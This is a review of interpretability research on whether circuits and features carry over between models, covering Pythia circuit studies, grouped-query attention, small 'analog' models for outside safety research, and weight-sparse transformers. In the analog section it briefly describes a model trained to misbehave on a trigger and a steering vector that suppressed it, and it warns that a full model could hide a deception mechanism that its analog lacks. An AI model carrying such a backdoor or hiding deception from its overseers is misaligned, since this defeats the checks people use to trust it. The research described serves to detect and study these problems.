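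The converted autoencoders were much better than random ones but worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 42% after conversion to the 9B model. One reason is that a converted autoencoder can use only as many dimensions as the small model has. Pythia 70M has 512 and Pythia 160M has 768, so an autoencoder converted from the first to the second cannot use a third of the larger model's dimensions. It would also lack any feature that only the larger model represents.

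Conversion was still useful as a starting point, because further training of a converted autoencoder on Pythia 160M took 30–50% less computation to reach a high standard than training a new one. Chen and colleagues also converted directions that make a model answer in a particular language. The converted directions worked almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others, so a good average would not guarantee that any particular feature carries over.

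### One algorithm across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the same circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using snapshots from throughout training. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models: identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to subjects, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

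For each snapshot, a program scored every connection between components by its estimated effect on the answer. It then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. For the indirect-object task, the experimenters also worked out the steps by hand in Pythia 160M:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry".
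2. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. Name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that has already appeared.

To test whether other models followed the same steps, they disrupted the heads expected to perform each step and compared the effect with that of disrupting every component that could influence the step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. The algorithm was not identical at every size, since the 160M model, unlike the larger ones, did not use duplicate-token heads.

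The algorithm also stayed the same when the heads carrying it out changed. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance hardly changed. A list of important heads can therefore go out of date as a single model trains, even if the description of the algorithm remains correct.

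One result seems to conflict with the retrieval-head experiments. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia on this task by lowering the wrong name's score, but Gupta and colleagues found that they lower the right name's score. The difference may come from the choice of heads, because Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if removing it made the model worse. That rule excludes any head that suppresses the right name, "Mary", more than the wrong name, "John".

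Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. This evidence is weak for most of the tasks because, with six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the task about years had a correlation above that threshold.

### Different heads in other model families

All the Pythia models have a similar design and the same training text, which makes them an easy test of whether an algorithm carries over. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared models of similar size from different developers. The three models each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 7 billion in total. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy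 on the indirect-object task:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. This also broadly held for three other tasks, so a circuit found in one model family can be a poor guide to a model of the same size from another family.

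However, these results don't establish that the algorithms differ, because self-repair could hide the role of some heads. Removing the name movers from Pythia 1B slightly improved its accuracy, just as removing retrieval heads from the same model did no net harm in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. But when Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to favour the wrong name, showing that these late heads mattered even though removing the name movers alone had done no harm. In Xu's tests, GPT-2 small favoured the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the original study, so the prompts or the scoring may have differed.

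It is also hard to tell which parts of a circuit are specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They first used the same automated method as Tigges and colleagues to find circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. The circuits mostly contained the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

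If most of a circuit consists of general-purpose parts, finding similar circuits in two models may reveal little about how they do a particular task. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem for the indirect-object task because they tested the individual steps, but their results for the other three tasks are more vulnerable to it.

### When and where a kind of head appears

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

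| Kind of correspondence | What the two components share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Only the first is necessary for two components to count as doing the same thing, but the others make a match more convincing. Induction heads, for example, appear at similar times in training in models of different sizes, tend to be at similar depths, and work with previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

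Trott examined when and where previous-token heads develop in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs at each size that differed only in random seed. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten stories of about 1,000 words and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. Trott then used the highest average in each model to track how these heads developed.

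Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes, and one curve fitted to all four accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, it began slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The peak may be higher partly because larger models have more heads to choose from. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 70M has 48, so the best of 384 would probably score higher even if the typical head were no different.

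The position of the strongest heads varied more. In the 14M model, they were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, even though the runs had the same design and data. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott measured what the heads attend to but did not test whether the models depend on them.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined every attention head instead of one kind. They trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer design and five copies of each 12-layer design. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. This dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. When heads could be matched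 across layers, most still matched one at a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guide to finding a head in a new model, but exact position is unreliable even between two copies of the same model. The deepest models in this experiment had 12 layers, so it is unclear how unstable the middle of an 80-layer model would be. Training choices also matter, since a form of weight decay made the heads considerably more consistent between copies.

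Heads with the same attention pattern can also differ in importance. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes removing heads that seemed to help Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. This had clear effects in the 14M model but very small effects in the 410M model, and none in the layer of that model that did the task best.

### Shared key-value heads

In a standard transformer, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Many newer models therefore use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. In each layer of Qwen2.5 7B, for example, each of the four key-value heads serves seven of the 28 query heads, so switching off one key-value head disrupts all seven.

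Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design affects how concentrated a circuit is more than model size does. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models. It counted how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the performance on each task:

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts known to every model in the family |
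|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The induction task used a repeated sequence of random tokens, so it required no knowledge of language. Pythia 160M could not do it, so its entry doesn't describe a working circuit. The factual task used prompts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh's text gives eight removals for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on the factual task, but the accompanying results give one.

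If these counts mean what they appear to, the large models now in use could be easier to study than Pythia, since many of them share keys and values. But the counts use different units. Each removal in Pythia affects one query head, while a removal in Qwen2.5 can affect six or seven. Converting the induction results to query heads gives a different picture:

| Model | Removals | Query heads affected, at most | Share of all query heads |
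|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 22 | 6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 28 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 | 14 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 36 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 42 | 5% |

By this count, the Qwen2.5 circuits are no more concentrated than the Pythia ones. The new figures are upper limits, because some of the affected query heads may have had no part in the task. Sharing may still make circuits easier to disrupt without reducing the number of heads they use.

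This doesn't explain the factual results, since one removal in Qwen2.5 affects at most seven query heads and Pythia needed at least 50 heads removed. But in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in layer 0, the first layer, for both facts and indirect objects. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in models of every size. Removing a layer-0 head could therefore break nearly all of the model's processing without locating a circuit for facts or names.

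A good control would be to remove other heads from the same layer, or to measure the damage to ordinary text. Venkatesh's control for the indirect-object task was a random head from a middle layer, which is a much easier comparison. Xu did use heads from the same layer. In OLMo 1B, removing selected layer-0 heads lowered accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week by 81 points, but removing random layer-0 heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage would have occurred whichever heads Xu had chosen. Early layers are also critical in Falcon-H1, which combines attention with another kind of component. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing the non-attention components from the first third of its layers cut its MMLU score from 57% to 26%, while removing them from the last third cut it only to 54%.

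The indirect-object counts have another weakness. The Pythia models' average logit difference ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured at least 3.95 in every Pythia model they tested. In Pythia 1.4B, "80% damage" was therefore a fall of only about 0.33 points, which could easily take fewer removals than reducing a strong preference by the same percentage.

Besides attention, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. Results varied a great deal even within Pythia, where the type of attention stayed the same. On the facts each model could recall, the number of removals fell from 135 in the smallest model to 36 and then to 4 in the largest. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that size alone doesn't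 determine how concentrated a circuit looks. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

### Releasing small models to study large ones

Whether findings carry over from small models to large ones also matters for policy, because outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading commercial models. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar design and the same training data, and would be trained further to imitate the large model's outputs. Outside researchers could then look for safety problems in the analog and develop remedies, which the company could apply to the full model.

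This approach has an advantage over studying whichever small models are available. Using models with the same design and training data removes two of the main differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5, and the results of Tigges and colleagues suggest that algorithms for simple tasks often carry over within a model family.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks far too low if the analog must learn from all the same data as the frontier model. Their estimate allows 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training, which is enough for only about 170 billion tokens if each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and training takes six operations per parameter per token. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens. At the same price, 10 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million.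 A large company could still afford this, so the cost is not a decisive objection.

Whether findings would carry over reliably matters more. On this, the proposal cites experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to misbehave when it encountered a trigger, then found a vector that prevented this. Once converted for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the vector cut their rate of misbehaviour from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another, vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

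These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas an analog at the proposed limits would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the full model. Converting a vector also requires a map between the two models, which outsiders couldn't fit without access to the large one. A steering vector can work even if the two models compute the behaviour differently, so its success is weak evidence that they share a circuit.

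Some circuits would be missing from the analog. The proposed limits would allow Chinchilla an analog of 0.35 to 3.5 billion parameters, but even the 7B model couldn't match an answer to its letter. Training the analog to imitate the large model might teach it this skill, since Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen too few multiple-choice questions. But an imitator can produce the same answers by a different method. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and it applies to analogs too. So even if researchers found no mechanism for deception in the analog, the full model could still have one.

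### Whether large models converge

Upadhyay and colleagues also rely on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of the world. If models do converge, findings should carry over more easily as they improve. Much of the evidence comes from comparing two networks using similarity scores like the one used to find block structure in image classifiers, which compared two layers.

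*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width or depth can raise similarity scores between networks even when the networks don't agree more. To see how width can do this, suppose two networks each assign random vectors to the same 100 texts. With thousands of dimensions, all the vectors are nearly at right angles, so both networks treat every pair of texts as about equally different. Some scores would then be close to 1 even though the networks have nothing in common.

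To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, and according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it still rises clearly with model size. Two large models may therefore both place "violin" closest to "cello" but differ in how close they place them, or in where they place both relative to "justice". Matching neighbours may be enough to recognize a shared feature, but they are weaker support for moving a direction from one model to another with a single linear map, because that depends on the overall layout.

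Agreement between models may also be limited to the early stages of processing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this pattern holds generally, findings about how models process a question should carry over better than findings about how they produce an answer, which matter more for safety.

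The early agreement may not come from training, because untrained networks scored 0.864 in a separate comparison. These figures are not corrected for width and depth, so they are a rough guide at best. The models also came from different developers, and an analog should resemble its own large model more closely than these models resemble each other.

Researchers could still use analogs to develop methods and form hypotheses about the full model. The danger is accepting a result from the analog without checking it, especially for effects that change with size. In the Pythia experiments, for example, losing retrieval heads did lasting damage to the 12B model, but the 410M model recovered completely. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour unique to large models might not appear in analogs, and call for continued testing. Companies would have to do much of that testing themselves,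 so the requirement would be more useful if it also obliged them to repeat a sample of outside findings on the full model and publish how many held up.

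## Widening models whose weights are mostly zero

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing almost all of a model's weights to be zero. Superposition is easy in an ordinary, or dense, model because each neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. A neuron with only a few connections has less scope for it.

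### Training with few connections

The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 stream dimensions. Each training step had two parts:

1. The optimizer adjusted the weights as usual.
2. In every weight matrix, the program kept the largest weights, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

The share of non-zero weights fell gradually from 100% to its target over the first half of training. A weight at zero could become non-zero again, because the optimizer kept calculating how changing it would affect the loss. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. At many points in the network, the program also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations.

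### Finding the smallest circuit

The experimenters wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and the edges between them. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

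Each node had a switch that either left it alone or froze it at its average activation. The search left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted the switches to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

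Some of the 16-fold difference probably comes from measuring size in edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 20. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, using small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third.

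### How one model closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark:

| Token | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | positive | positive |
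| Opening single mark | positive | negative |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single mark.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Some but not all of the circuit's nodes were monosemantic across the whole training distribution.

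Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket detector's output over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### What the extra width does

For a model of a given size, allowing fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues then widened the model while keeping the number of layers fixed, which improved this trade-off. When they also held the number of non-zero weights constant, the wider model made better predictions and had smaller circuits.

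A simple count helps explain why. Suppose the matrix feeding a layer's neurons has 84,000 non-zero weights at every width, and the layer has four neurons per stream dimension.

| Stream dimensions | Neurons | Share of weights that are non-zero | Connections into each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 2% | about 20 |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.5% | about 10 |
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.125% | about 5 |

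Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and halves the connections each one has. Features that had to share a neuron can move to separate ones, and each neuron has fewer inputs to mix. The nonzero weights can also be placed among more possible connections, which helps the model's predictions. In a dense model, widening the stream instead gives every neuron more connections.

Small circuits are only indirect evidence of separate roles, because two small circuits can share nodes. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much greater width might fix this, since sparse autoencoders often have millions of features and these models had only thousands of dimensions. But some of the added width may go unused, because their training method leaves many neurons dead.

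A second measure tested whether each node worked as a simple on-off signal, by replacing its activation with one of two values. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, larger models generally performed better under this replacement, although the results were noisy. Allowing more non-zero weights also improved results, but it made circuits larger. The best number of non-zero weights therefore depends on whether interpretability means smaller circuits or nodes that act more like on-off signals.

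*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar benefit from width in models whose activations, rather than weights, are mostly zero. Only the most active neurons in each feed-forward layer pass on a signal, and a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

### Explaining single weights

With so few connections left, researchers can try to explain them one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, posted in July 2026, set single feed-forward weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. Two numbers then tested each rule:

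- Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule holds.
- Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule does not hold.

A good rule has high recovery and low inverse. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model had the rule "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only at those words undid all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it could not apply to more than half of all tokens.

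| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of non-zero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the last column. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

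The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of these larger-effect weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. Width may also have contributed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the two story models as having the same architecture, but Drori lists a dense model with 128 stream dimensions and a sparse one of about the right sparsity with 1,024. If those were the models tested, the sparse one was eight times as wide.

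Even in a sparse model, a neuron can have a broader role than its individual weights. One neuron in OpenAI's model responded to numbers in general. It had nine non-zero input weights, and the rules for them distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other cases. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most were simple checks for particular tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would count as unexplained.

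### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model. Drori pruned sparse models for a nonsense task, continuing a text with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about ten. Pruning therefore finds real abilities more easily, but it can also produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

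Some nodes also changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a node tracked the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the full model its activity at the end of the sentence did not depend on that name.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using sentences that always paired a male and a female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been doing something else.

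Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. These experiments set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' method of fixing them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful but added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their prediction about long lists is therefore valuable evidence, because it held in the full model.

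### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the parts built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Skipping scattered zeros means using the slower parts, so in theory it saves time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below 1%. They expect better software to help but think that sparse models can never be fully as efficient as dense ones.

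They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so models trained on trillions of tokens may be harder to interpret.

The tasks were very simple too. The experimenters explained only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit was hard to isolate. Its six main channels had 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the explanation had another 1,217.

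### An interpretable model with 8 billion parameters

Evidence at a larger size comes from a different design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, posted in August 2026, describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs whose weights are not sparse. Just before the output, an added module splits the model's final vector into three parts:

vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

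The known part draws on more than 33,000 concepts that a program labelled in the training text. Each concept has its own direction. Training penalizes the known and unknown parts for carrying the same information.

Across a 1,000-fold range of training compute, larger runs separated the two parts better, and the improvement depended more on model size than on the amount of text. The concepts' share of the prediction also rose, reaching 88% in Steerling-8B. But the library stayed the same size throughout, so the module's share of the parameters fell from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. This shift could explain some of the trend.

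The separation was also hard to forecast. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, where lower is better. A curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16, while one based on model size and training text predicted 0.62. The score worsened sharply late in the main training run, and further training with a revised penalty lowered it from 1.91 to 1.55.

This is weak evidence about the roles of individual units, because the designers gave each known concept its own direction and Madsen and colleagues measured only the added module. Neurons in the layers below could be as polysemantic as those in any dense model.

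### Bridges to dense models

If sparse models can't compete with dense models, their main use may be to explain dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, which are maps that convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They placed one before every attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, both to convert activations accurately and to make mixed runs match the dense model's predictions. A mixed run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

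The experimenters tested the bridges on a sparse model and a dense model with four layers each. In one test, the input contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark, then used a bridge to convert that change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, which made a line starting with "return" look like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect.

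The dense model evidently uses information that the sparse model's channel also represents, but it could compute that information by different steps. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. To limit the compute required, they suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

Other methods avoid training a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention sparse while preserving its performance. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. The values passed between the two sparse matrices serve as new units, each with few connections. Circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits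 from methods that train a replacement for part of the model. Yan and colleagues applied the approach successfully to a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in GPT-2 small, and had to fine-tune the result.

Dense models may also need less untangling than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. That comparison doesn't include weight-sparse models, so it doesn't show how much simpler their circuits are than the best ones researchers can find in a dense model.
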